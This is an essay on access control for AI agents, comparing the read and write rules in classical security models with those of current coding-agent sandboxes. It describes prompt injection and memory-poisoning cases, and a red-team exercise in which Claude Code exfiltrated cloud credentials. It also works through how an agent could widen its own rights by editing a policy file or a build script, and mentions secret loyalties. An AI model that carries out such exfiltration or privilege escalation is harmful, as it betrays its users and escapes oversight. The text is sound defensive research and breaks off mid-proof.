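# Read and write access in the security of AI agents

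## Reading, writing, confidentiality and integrity

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only returns text, it can also run commands, edit files, call online services or send mail. Limiting what an agent can do is largely a matter of access control, the branch of computer security that deals with which people and programs may do what to which data. The two goals of access control that matter most here are confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means that information does not reach those who are not entitled to it. Integrity means that only those entitled to change data and programs change them, and only in permitted ways. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, illustrated the difference with a payroll system, in which confidentiality keeps employees from finding out their boss's salary and integrity keeps them from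 changing their own.

The standard sandboxes for coding agents restrict writing more tightly than reading. This makes it easy to dispute the claim that designers of safety measures for AI agents attend to what agents read and disclose but neglect what they change. Judging the claim requires defining reading, disclosing and changing precisely, and computer security researchers did much of that work fifty years ago.

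### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. The program around the model gives it a block of text, called the context, which contains the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to open a file. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the program stops it. Girrens and Wang (2026) pointed out in *SPA*, a security design for agents that keep information between requests, that the model makes a new decision after each tool result, so whatever a tool returns can steer the next decision.

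An agent receives instructions and information in the same stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which is which. This allows prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text is in a web page, an email, a file or a tool's output, and direct when someone types it into the prompt. Girrens and Wang assume the user's request is trusted, so they study only injections in material the agent fetches.

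Their own example shows what the notion of injection leaves out. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch a supplier's invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains a malicious instruction and an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. Only the instruction is a prompt injection. The account number doesn't tell the agent to do anything, so a filter that caught every injected instruction would miss it, and the agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still pay the wrong party.

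### Principals, permissions and authority

A principal is a person, program or agent to which a system assigns access rights. An object is a file, folder, database record or other container of information. A permission is a rule that allows one principal to perform one kind of operation on one object. The usual way to show permissions is an access matrix, a grid with a row for each principal and a column for each object. Each cell lists the operations that principal may perform on that object.

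Sandhu insisted on distinguishing human users from "subjects", the running programs that act for them. One user can have several subjects with different rights. For instance, someone cleared for top secret can log in at the secret level, and the programs in that session then get only secret-level rights. An AI agent is also a subject running on somebody's behalf, and in principle it need not have all of that person's rights.

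A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, network addresses and processes a program can reach. The operating system, or some other layer outside the model, enforces the limit regardless of the model's output, so a prompt telling the model to leave a folder alone is not a sandbox. The workspace is the folder in which an agent may work and usually write.

A principal may be able to do far more than its permissions show. Its authority is everything it can bring about, including through other programs that act on what it writes. Kenneth Biba gave an early example in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. In the Multics operating system, the list of who could use a file was stored in the folder above it, so anyone who could modify a folder could grant themselves access to everything underneath, whatever the permissions on the individual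 files.

A modern example is a coding agent that has permission to edit a release script, the file of commands that builds software and sends it to users, but no permission to publish anything. A build server runs the script every night with the company's publishing key. The server is a relying program, meaning one that acts on a file or record without checking who wrote it. Although the agent's permissions cover only one text file, its authority therefore extends to every customer's machine.

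### What "access" runs together

Saying that an agent "has access" to something can mean three things. A read brings information into the agent's context. A write changes state that lasts after the operation ends, and includes deletion. Disclosure occurs when information reaches someone not entitled to it, through a reply, a message or a network request.

Biba defined observing and modifying by their effects. A subject observes information if the information can affect the subject's own state. A subject modifies information if it changes the result of a later observation. Executing a program file counted as observing it, since the machine has to read the instructions. Requesting a service from another program counted as modifying, because the request changes what that program does next.

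His list of operations rightly omits disclosure, which is an outcome. Disclosure mostly happens through a write to a place where the wrong person can read. A rule that stops an agent posting to unknown websites therefore restricts writing, but its purpose is usually to prevent leaks, and it does nothing to protect the files in the workspace. A design can contain many limits on writing and still do little to protect integrity.

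The boundaries get harder to draw with ordinary actions:

- **A sent email** is a write, since the message stays in the recipient's mailbox, and it is also a disclosure if the recipient had no right to the contents. If software at the other end acts on incoming mail, the email may set off further changes that the sender has no permission to make directly.
- **A web request** looks like a read, and the page that comes back is one. The request itself is closer to what Biba called invocation, and so to a write. By convention a simple page fetch should not alter anything on the server, but servers are free to ignore the convention, and a request can cancel a booking or delete a record. The address can also carry data outwards. An agent that fetches an address with a customer's details tacked on the end has handed those details to whoever runs the server.
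- **A log entry** is a write that exists for others to read. It matters a good deal whether the agent can only add lines or can also alter old ones. Sandhu described a scheme in which every program may append to the audit trail and only system managers may read it. Appending is harmless to the earlier record, but a line copied from a hostile web page can still mislead the person, or the other agent, that reads the log.

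Sometimes the agent itself later reads what it wrote. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that, during research, reads a web page containing an instruction to send out the customer list whenever backups come up. The agent saves a note in its own words. Weeks later, a user mentions backups, and the agent recalls the note and sends out the list. The harm is a disclosure, but it depends on an earlier write that looked like routine note-taking.

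Disclosure can also happen without a read in the sense above. If an agent runs a command that copies a password file straight to a remote server, the passwords leak without ever entering the model's context. A limit on what the model sees therefore protects a secret only if it also applies to the commands the model can run. Disclosure can even happen without any lasting change. In Sandhu's example, one program signals another by seizing a large part of a computer's memory, and the second program receives the signal by detecting the shortage. Such "covert channels" fall outside the classical models.

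### No read up, no write down

The Bell-LaPadula model, developed for the US Air Force in the early 1970s, gives every subject and every object a label from an ordered set, such as unclassified, secret and top secret. Write λ(s) for the label of a subject and λ(o) for the label of an object. In Sandhu's formulation the model adds two conditions to whatever ordinary permissions already require:

- *No read up:* s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
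- *No write down:* s may write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

The reading rule is easier to justify than the writing rule, which prevents someone with a secret clearance from writing an unclassified memo. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) explains why the writing rule is needed. A subject that can read a secret file and write a public one at the same time might copy the secret contents into the public file. The public file's label would then be false, and the system would no longer have an accurate record of where its secrets are. The system must therefore not allow that combination of access.

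The rule targets programs, and people can legitimately get round it by logging in at a lower level. Sandhu's example of three users shows why it targets programs. Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick is honest, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor secretly makes a copy that Harry can open. An agent that has read a hostile web page is in much the same position as Harry's editor, because it can leak secrets even though the person it works for may be entirely trustworthy. Bell exempted some subjects from the rule if someone first demonstrated that they would never mix levels. It is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate that for a language model whose behaviour depends on whatever text it last read.

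### No read down, no write up

Biba's best-known policy, strict integrity, turns both rules round. The labels, written ω, now rank trustworthiness.

- *No read down:* s may read o only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o).
- *No write up:* s may write o only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o).

A subject may not read material less trustworthy than itself or write to material more trustworthy than itself. The writing rule stops direct sabotage, and the reading rule stops indirect sabotage, where a well-behaved program does damage because somebody fed it bad data or code.

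Both models can be applied to the coding agent, which is trying to read a public web page and edit the release script. Two levels are enough for each model. For confidentiality, the page is public and the script is private because it names internal servers. For integrity, the page is untrusted because anyone might have written it, and the script is trusted. The agent also needs a label, and the table shows the result of each choice.

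| Model | Agent's label | Read the page | Post to the page | Read the script | Edit the script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula | private | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bell-LaPadula | public | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Biba | trusted | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Biba | untrusted | yes | yes | yes | no |

Under Bell-LaPadula, the agent can read the page and edit the script whichever label it has. It can therefore copy a stranger's text from the page into the next release without breaking a rule, because information may flow from public to private. A public agent can even overwrite a script it may not read. Sandhu noted this oddity, and that some systems prevent it by allowing subjects to write only at their own level. That restriction would stop the public agent here, but a private agent could still copy the stranger's text into the script. Bell-LaPadula does prevent the agent from leaking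 the script, because no label lets it both read the script and post to the page.

Biba's rules give the opposite result. The agent cannot both read the page and edit the script under any label, so the poisoned release cannot happen by that route. But under either label, the agent may read the script and post it publicly.

Swapping "read" and "write" in the Bell-LaPadula rules gives Biba's rules. Sandhu went further and held that there is no fundamental difference between the two models. Each lets information flow in only one direction through an ordered set of labels, and a system that can enforce one can enforce the other after some relabelling.

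An organisation that wants to protect both confidentiality and integrity can give everything two labels and apply both sets of rules. An agent marked private and untrusted may read the web page and the script but not write to either. An agent marked private and trusted may read and edit the script but not read the page. No combination of labels lets an agent look things up on the web and then edit the script, as developers want.

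Biba recognized this drawback and described two looser policies. The ring policy drops the reading rule and keeps the writing rule. A trusted subject may read anything but is responsible for checking what it reads. That might be acceptable for a conventional program, since a programmer can write the checks and someone else can verify them. But it is doubtful that an agent open to prompt injection can reliably check what it reads, as the policy assumes.

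The other policy, the low-water mark, lets the subject read less trustworthy data but lowers its label to match the least trustworthy thing it has read. The coding agent could open the web page but would then lose the right to edit the script. Biba called this "rather disagreeable", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and regain access only by restarting. Some recent defences for agents work similarly, labelling the context according to everything that has entered it.

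### Where the mirror breaks

Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's model, points out that a subject must read a secret to leak it but can corrupt data without reading anything.

A designer can prevent an agent from leaking a secret either by keeping the secret from the agent and the commands it runs, or by blocking every route out. Either is enough if it holds completely. Only limits on writing can fully prevent corruption, because an agent that has never read anything hostile can still misunderstand a request and delete the wrong folder. Biba classed errors inside a program as internal threats and left them to program verification, which means proving that code does what it should. Nobody can yet verify a large language model in that sense, but access control can stop a faulty program from writing to files it has no need to change.

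### The military precedent

Security designers have favoured confidentiality before. In a 1977 MITRE report, Biba observed that protection policies to date had dealt with who may see information. His counterexample was a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs use it, but military logistics depends on it in an emergency. A single secrecy label cannot express that everyone should be able to read the database but hardly anyone should be able to change it.

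The US Department of Defense (1985) issued criteria for rating the security of computer systems, which became known as the Orange Book. Their stated purpose was to meet trust requirements "with particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data". They also required systems to protect audit records from alteration and the security mechanisms themselves from tampering. Chokhani (1992) summed up the focus as guarding information against disclosure and system resources against modification. The criteria therefore protected the security mechanisms from unauthorised changes, but protected users' data mainly from disclosure.

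According to the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991), many commercial users found the criteria's emphasis on disclosure excessive, and the criteria paid too little attention to integrity.

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that military security is chiefly about keeping secrets, whereas commercial security is mostly about preventing fraud and error, which requires its own mechanisms. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a meeting held that October in response to their paper to lay the groundwork for a model of integrity.

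Clark and Wilson took their two main ideas from bookkeeping. The first is the well-formed transaction, which means that users may change important data only through programs that someone has certified to leave the data in a consistent state. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk who takes money out of one account must make a matching entry in another, so books that don't balance reveal a change made outside the procedure. Each permission specifies a person, a program and the data that person may use the program on, so no one has a general right to edit the file. Information from outside, such as an order a customer has typed in, enters through a program that either turns it into a valid record or rejects it, a mechanism that Biba's strict policy lacks.

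The other idea is separation of duty, which divides a task among several people so that none can commit fraud alone. In purchasing, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods and a third authorises payment. If a buyer invents an order, no delivery record will match it. Clark and Wilson also applied the principle to programs, requiring that whoever certifies a program for use on some data must not be able to run it on that data. They accepted that people can defeat these controls by colluding.

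On these principles, the coding agent would lose the right to edit the release script directly. It could instead run a procedure that proposes a change, checks that the change touches only certain lines, and records the proposal for a developer to approve. The agent could then read any web page and still contribute to the script, which Biba's model doesn't allow under either label. The protection would depend on how good the check is and how independent the approver is. A second copy of the same model, reading the same page, would be a poor approver, because text that misled one copy may well mislead the other.

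## Three versions of the claim, checked against real designs

Once reading, writing and disclosure are kept apart, the complaint that safety designs neglect what agents change turns out to contain three different claims:

1. Designs restrict writing less than reading.
2. Designs restrict where an agent may write, but ignore who later relies on what it wrote.
3. The least protected writes are those to the agent's own controls: its memory, its settings and its scorer, meaning the code, tests or reward function that judges its work.

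Evidence against one version of the claim may not refute the others. Suppose a sandbox lets an agent read the whole disk but write to only one folder. That refutes the first version for that product but not the second, because a build server may still run whatever the agent leaves in the folder, as with the release script. The third could also be true if the folder holds the agent's notes to itself or the tests used to grade it.

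The first claim is the easiest to check because vendors publish their default rules. The designers restricted writing more than reading if the files an agent can write without approval are only some of the files it can read without approval. This comparison is crude, since one writable file can matter more than a thousand readable ones. It also leaves out network limits, which are mostly meant to prevent leaks.

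### Safeguards on text, secrets and weights

A typical chatbot safeguard checks the text entering and leaving the chatbot. Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues at Meta released in 2023, is a language model that classifies the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. It has no rules about lasting changes, which fits the first claim, but a plain chatbot makes hardly any such changes. Once a chatbot can run code, its developer has to manage write access too. The AI company Anthropic makes the changes temporary on its chat service, claude.ai. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the code runs in a closed-off environment on the company's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session.

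Older work on confining programs is also mostly about preventing leaks. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. He noted that the program could store the data until its owner next called it, write it to a file the owner can read, send it in a message, or encode it in the customer's bill, since the owner gets a copy. Several of these are writes, and Lampson's remedies restrict them, but only to prevent leaks. A program that ruined the customer's data would still count as confined if it leaked nothing.

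*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines how to confine a future AI more capable than people. The AI, called an oracle, acts on the world only by answering questions. A central worry is that it might manipulate people through its answers. An oracle proposal needs few rules about write access because it removes nearly all of it, so the paper is weak evidence that write access has been neglected. Still, anyone applying its ideas to an agent with a command line will find little about which files the agent should be able to change.

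The case of model weights is stronger. Weights are the numbers that training produces and determine how a model behaves. Copying them is enough to steal the model, and altering them changes its behaviour for everyone who uses it. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights: Preventing Theft and Misuse of Frontier Models*. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that this kind of security isn't enough and that an AI system also needs integrity, meaning that nobody has secretly changed it in ways that compromise its behaviour.

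One such change is a secret loyalty, where a model advances the interests of a particular person or government without telling its users. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) calls the threat neglected. Researchers can already train such loyalties into models with downloadable weights, and auditors who see only the model's answers may miss them.

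Recent law is more balanced between read and write access. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer". The law, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), also counts the unauthorised access, modification or theft of weights as a critical safety incident if death or injury results.

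That formally treats modification as seriously as theft, but SB 53 only requires developers to describe their practices and doesn't set a technical standard for them. A saboteur can also change the weights indirectly by poisoning the training data. Because the change happens during an authorised training run, protecting the finished file doesn't prevent it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore urges developers to treat the integrity of the whole training pipeline as a security problem, with access controls that apply even to executives.

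All this concerns people who tamper with models. It supports the first claim as a description of where security researchers have focused, but we can learn little from it about the limits on agents themselves.

### Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the developer's computer and can use its files, command line and network. Anthropic explained that at launch it could read freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. In the terms above, R was everything the user could read and W was empty.

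Users soon paid less attention to the approval prompts, so Anthropic added a sandbox for shell commands, meaning the commands that Claude runs as if typing them into a terminal. As of October 2026, Anthropic's documentation gives these defaults for a command inside the sandbox:

- It can read the entire computer, except for certain blocked directories.
- It can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the user has added.
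- Its list of permitted internet domains starts empty.

W is therefore a small part of R. R even includes credential files, such as saved keys to a cloud account, because the sandbox has no built-in list of secrets to hide. To protect them, users have to name each file or turn on a setting that blocks commands from reading the home directory and other places where personal files are usually kept.

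The write limits are looser in practice than this suggests, because the sandbox is off by default. It also covers only shell commands, so Claude's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it. If a required software package is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without the sandbox.

Without the sandbox, the limits depend on the permission mode. According to Anthropic's November 2026 security documentation, Claude Code in manual mode starts with read-only permissions and asks before editing a file or running most commands. It also asks before its file tools read anything outside the folder where the user started it, so reading is more restricted than it was at launch. But these permission prompts are not an enforced boundary, and a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user can.

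Interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode instead of manual mode. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Much of the protection against a bad write in a typical new session therefore comes from this classifier, which Anthropic found catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they happen. This protection is weaker than an operating-system limit, but it doesn't make writing less restricted than reading, since the same classifier also guards against leaks.

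### Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, applies its sandbox by default. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three modes, none of which restricts reading more than writing. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, the usual one for local work, it can also edit files and run routine commands within the workspace. The third mode, which has the word "danger" in its name, removes the limits.

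Network access is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends workspace-write mode if the folder is under version control, and read-only mode otherwise. Version control makes it easier for the user to undo a bad change, so the recommendation reflects a concern about writing.

OpenAI's Windows sandbox shows the same priority in more detail. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (May 2026), OpenAI engineer David Wiesen wrote that the team needed "reasonable limits on two things: file writes and network access", a list that does not include file reads.

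The team first looked at what Windows already offers, including Mandatory Integrity Control, which gives programs and files integrity levels and enforces Biba's "no write up" rule between them. Codex would have run at the low level, with the workspace marked low too. The team rejected this because every other low-integrity program on the machine could then also write to the developer's project.

Their first prototype used a "write-restricted token" instead. Windows attaches a token to every running program to record whose rights the program has. It normally checks once whether the user may open a file, but a write-restricted token adds a second check, for writes only, of whether a separate list of identities also has permission. The team created an identity called "sandbox-write", added it to the list, and gave it rights to the workspace. A command could then read whatever the user could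 read, but a write outside the workspace would normally fail the second check.

Limiting network access was harder. The prototype set configuration values that sent web traffic to a dead address, but any program that ignored those values could still reach the network. A proper firewall rule needed a separate Windows user account for the agent's commands. Windows accounts can't normally read each other's personal folders, so OpenAI's engineers did extra work to remove that limit. They had the setup program grant the new account permission to read the real user's folder and several system directories.

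Newer versions of Codex do let users restrict reading. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta, that set each path to read, write or deny. Codex treats writing as a greater privilege than reading, so write includes read access, while deny blocks both. A user can hide password files inside an otherwise writable project, but can't let Codex change a file without also letting it read that file. Bell-LaPadula permits that odd combination of write access without read access.

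OpenAI's staff work under similar rules. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives examples of commands that Codex may run outside the sandbox without approval, all of which only look things up. One group lists and displays proposed code changes on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Another inspects the state and logs of company servers.

### Gemini CLI, Zed and the reason reading is open

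The pattern extends beyond the two largest vendors. *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes the default sandbox profile for Google's terminal coding agent on Apple computers. The profile confines writes to the project folder but allows broad file reads and network access. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the first claim were true, because the profile protects files from changes and does very little to stop a leak. The code editor Zed has a sandbox for its agent's terminal commands that limits file writes and outbound connections.

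Developers have a good reason to leave read access open. The compilers, libraries and settings that a project depends on are spread across a developer's computer, and an agent that can't read them often can't build the project. Claude Code's sandbox and Codex try to keep secrets in by blocking network access, which works only if the block is complete.

Outgoing traffic often isn't fully restricted. In Claude Code, the sandbox's list of permitted domains doesn't apply to the built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules, and many sessions have no sandbox. In a February 2026 exercise that Anthropic reported, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's saved Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.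 A limit on changing files would have made no difference. Anthropic concluded that only controlling outgoing traffic and keeping the credentials out of reach would have stopped the attack.

This counts against the first claim. Coding agents restrict reading less than writing, and in this exercise the looser rule on reading led directly to a successful attack.

### Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, restricts reading about as much as writing. Its users are less likely to understand shell commands, so Anthropic didn't want to rely on their judgement. The first version ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. From there, Claude could see only two folders on the real machine, one chosen by the user and one for settings, so reads and writes had the same outer limit.

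Within that boundary, write access can be narrower than read access but not broader. Cowork offers three kinds of access to a folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The last makes deletion a separate right, which Codex's three settings don't do.

Cowork sessions have since moved to Anthropic's servers, but they still reach only the local folders the user has connected. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* sorts the agent's tools into read tools and write tools, and warns that write tools "inherently carry more risk". Running a command or clicking on the screen counts as writing. Claude asks before permanently deleting a file, even in the mode that skips all other approvals.

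The control is coarser in some settings. For organisations that use Claude Desktop through a third party, Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes a list of folders that administrators allow users to attach. Inside an attached folder, the agent can read and write everything the user can. Cowork also has a computer use feature, in which Claude clicks and types in the user's own applications. Claude must ask before it first uses an application, but after that no sandbox separates it from what is on the screen.

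Cowork also scans untrusted content for prompt injections before it reaches Claude's context. The scan is formally a limit on reading, but its main purpose is to stop hostile text from steering what Claude does next, so it protects integrity in the same way as Biba's "no read down" rule. Counting the restrictions on reading and on writing can therefore mislead, because some limits on reading exist to prevent bad writes.

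### Research on side effects

One branch of AI safety research is only about writing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. Nobody told the robot to protect the vase, and a designer can't list everything the robot should leave alone. An impact measure is a general penalty for changing things, which the designer subtracts from the agent's reward.

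The difficulty is to define "changing things" so that the agent can still do its job. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, proposed to measure which situations the agent has made harder to reach. Let s be the current state of the world and b the state that would have existed if the agent had done nothing. Let R(s, x) be the reachability of some state x from s, which equals γⁿ if getting there takes n steps, with γ slightly below 1, and equals 0 if getting there is impossible. (This R has nothing to do with the set of readable files above.) The penalty is:

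d(s, b) = the average, over all states x, of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

If an agent deletes a file that has no backup, the reachability of the state where the file exists drops from 1 to 0, which adds 1 to the sum before averaging. If a single command can restore the file, and γ = 0.99, the reachability drops only to 0.99, which adds 0.01. The penalty is therefore much larger for irreversible changes than for reversible ones, and the designer doesn't have to mention files.

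*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) instead penalises an action according to how much it raises or lowers the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. An agent that gave itself new permissions could therefore be penalised even if it had broken nothing.

This work shows that AI safety researchers have thought hard about the changes agents make. It is weaker evidence that deployed agents are safe, because both methods were developed in small grid worlds and the products described above rely on permissions and sandboxes. Impact measures also don't account for whether an agent is entitled to make a change, which is central to integrity. A user who asks an agent to delete ten thousand obsolete files wants a large impact. Changing one digit in a bank account number may be fraud, even though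 its impact is tiny by most measures.

### What research on agent permissions covers

Research on access control for agents deals with entitlement directly. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, surveyed work from 2024 to 2026 and divided it into four families:

- Policy specification and derivation turns a user's request or an organisation's rules into restrictions that a program can check.
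- Identity and delegation establishes whom an agent acts for and how much authority it can pass to other agents.
- Action and resource enforcement checks individual operations. For example, a system called Progent evaluates each tool call and its arguments against a policy, and ceLLMate intercepts the requests that a browser agent sends.
- Information-flow control follows data after the agent has read it, and limits what the data can influence and where it can go. Fides, one such system, tracks both confidentiality and integrity.

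This research covers write access too. Zhou and Zhang define the subject by the effects an agent may produce, and one of their examples involves only an unwanted change. A user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two others, each with permission to buy one, and together they buy two. No information leaks, and no agent exceeds its own limit. The remedy is a shared record in which an agent must reserve the purchase before making it, so the second agent finds nothing left to reserve.

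They also give a general condition for a policy to survive its translation into software. Write P for the policy the user approved, M(P) for the credentials and checks that implement it, E(M(P)) for everything those allow the agent to do, and α for a translation of those effects back into the terms of the policy. With ⟦P⟧ standing for the effects that the policy permits, the condition is:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

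In their example, the user lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that allows the agent to send any email. The credential is valid and the mail service checks it correctly, yet the agent can now write to Bob. Similarly, a user might approve a change to one line of a script, and the system might translate this into permission to edit the whole script. The condition applies equally to leaks and unwanted changes.

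However, the survey's main running example mostly concerns disclosure. In it, an assistant prepares a report from approved records and sends it to a recipient. Zhou and Zhang mark four points where the system must check authorisation: reading the records, delegating a review, passing data to an outside service, and releasing the report. None of these involves changing the records. The survey also has no separate category for agent memory or the scorer. It lists tracking a tool's indirect effects, such as an action the tool schedules for later, as an open problem.

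### How the first claim fares

The table compares the layers by their default rules.

| Layer | Reading and disclosure | Writing | Tighter side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat filters | Check prompts and replies | No rules, but little to restrict | Reading and disclosure |
| Confinement theory | Aims to stop leaks | Restricts writes that could carry a leak | Disclosure |
| Oracle proposals | Control questions and answers | Answers are the only way to act | Both strict |
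| Weight security | Main concern of the 2024 guidance | California law covers modification since 2025 | Disclosure, but less so now |
| Claude Code, manual mode | File tools read the starting folder freely | Asks before edits | Writing |
| Claude Code, shell sandbox (off by default) | Almost the whole computer; network closed at first | Working, temporary and added folders | Writing |
| Codex, workspace-write | Files almost anywhere; network off | Workspace and temporary folders | Writing |
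| Gemini CLI, default macOS sandbox profile | Broad reads, network open | Project folder | Writing |
| Claude Cowork | Connected folders only | Same folders, with read-only and no-delete options | Equal, or writing |
| Impact measures | No limits | Penalise changes | Writing |

The first claim is wrong about the agents that do the most writing. Their designers generally let them read far more than they can change, and Cowork, which restricts reading the most, restricts writing at least as much. The claim is more accurate about chat filters, confinement theory and the older guidance on weights, but chatbots and oracles had little opportunity to write anything.

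The claim is partly right, because the limits on writing are simple. Most of them just restrict the agent to writing inside a folder. Apart from some protected settings files, the sandboxes treat everything in that folder alike, whether it is a draft letter or a script that a server will run that night. The designers know about this, and OpenAI warns Codex users that other tools or people may later run, outside the sandbox, files that an agent has written. So the second claim goes too far if "ignore" means that nobody has noticed the problem. Default settings can't show whether a warning is enough, or whether an agent's memory, settings and scorer really are the least protected places it can write to. Answering those questions requires evidence of what happens after agents write there.

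## Files, settings and tools that widen what an agent can do

When a relying program has more rights than an agent and acts on a file the agent wrote, the agent benefits from rights it does not hold, as in the release script example. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy.

How much the agent gains depends on what the relying program does with the file. A program that counts the words in a draft letter gives the agent nothing useful. A backup program that looks up a server address in a settings file lets the agent choose where the backups go. A build server that runs the file as code lets the agent do anything the server can do. The agent's authority therefore includes anything the relying program can be made to do by changing the file's contents.

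Three kinds of file matter most:

| What the agent writes | Example | What acts on it later | What the agent can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files that other software executes | A release script | Build server, code editor, the developer's terminal | That software's rights |
| Files that define the agent's own permissions | A list of commands the agent may run without asking | The program that runs the agent | Any right that program can grant |
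| Tools and skills | A new tool, or instructions for a recurring job | The agent, in a later session | New actions, sometimes outside the sandbox |

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires it. Vendors can protect permission files fairly easily because they chose the file names. Project files are much harder to protect, since a company's build system may run scripts that no vendor knows about.

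### The safety question

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a principal can ever obtain a right it was not given. They started from the access matrix, where cell P[s, o] holds the rights of subject s over object o, and defined how the matrix can change.

In their model, a system has a fixed list of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells and then carries out a short series of operations. There are only six operations: enter a right into a cell, delete a right from a cell, create a subject, create an object, destroy a subject and destroy an object. For example, the owner of a file can share it with this command:

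CONFER-read(owner, friend, file): if *own* is in P[owner, file], enter *read* into P[friend, file].

A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right.

Leaks in this sense are often harmless. Sam sharing a file with Joe is a leak, and a system without any leaks would be useless. Harrison and his co-authors therefore advised removing the trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether the system is safe. Otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe", because an owner can always share. For a coding agent, this means deleting the developer's row and asking what the agent and the remaining programs could do together.

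### A matrix with one dangerous cell

Suppose a developer, an agent and a build server have these rights:

| | Project files | Policy file | Saved passwords | Release key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | read, write | read, write | read, write | none |
| Agent | read, write | read, write | none | none |
| Build server | read, execute | none | none | use |

The policy file is a text file that lists everyone's rights, and the system grants whatever the file lists. There is then one command for each right r:

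GRANT-r(p, q, o): if p may write the policy file, enter r into P[q, o].

(In the strict notation the policy file would need a special mark, because commands can recognise objects only by the rights in their rows and columns.)

At the start the agent can't touch the passwords or the release key. But it can add a line to the policy file that lets it read the passwords, another that lets it change them, and another that lets it use the key. After one more line, its row looks like this:

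| | Project files | Policy file | Saved passwords | Release key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read, write, execute | read, write | read, write | use |

The agent now has every right in the table, and it got them all through permitted edits to a text file. If the policy file can also take rights away, the agent could remove the developer's right to edit the file, and the developer could no longer reverse the change.

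Deleting the developer's row from the original matrix and removing the agent's right to write the policy file leaves nobody in the matrix who can edit the policy. No GRANT command can then run, so the matrix is safe for every right.

That conclusion is wrong if the build server runs the agent's files, because the list of commands is incomplete. It also needs this one:

BUILD(a, b, f, k): if a may write f, b may execute f and b may use k, enter *use* into P[a, k].

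The agent can now use the release key even though it cannot reach the policy file. It never holds the key and benefits only when the server runs. Harrison and colleagues modelled a similar case, in which one subject reads a file through another. Their command adds a right and immediately deletes it, but they still counted this as a leak because data could move while the right existed.

A security engineer who leaves the BUILD command out of the analysis will prove that a system without BUILD is safe, but the real system includes it. Most of the practical difficulty is in finding out which programs act on which files.

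### Undecidable in general, decidable in special cases

Even with a complete list of commands, the safety question of whether a right can leak is undecidable in general. No algorithm can answer it correctly for every protection system and starting matrix.

The proof shows that an access matrix can imitate any computer. It uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject in the matrix, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. One further right marks the cell being read and the machine's current state. Commands for each of the machine's rules check these rights, delete them and enter new ones. When the machine reaches unused tape, a command creates another subject.

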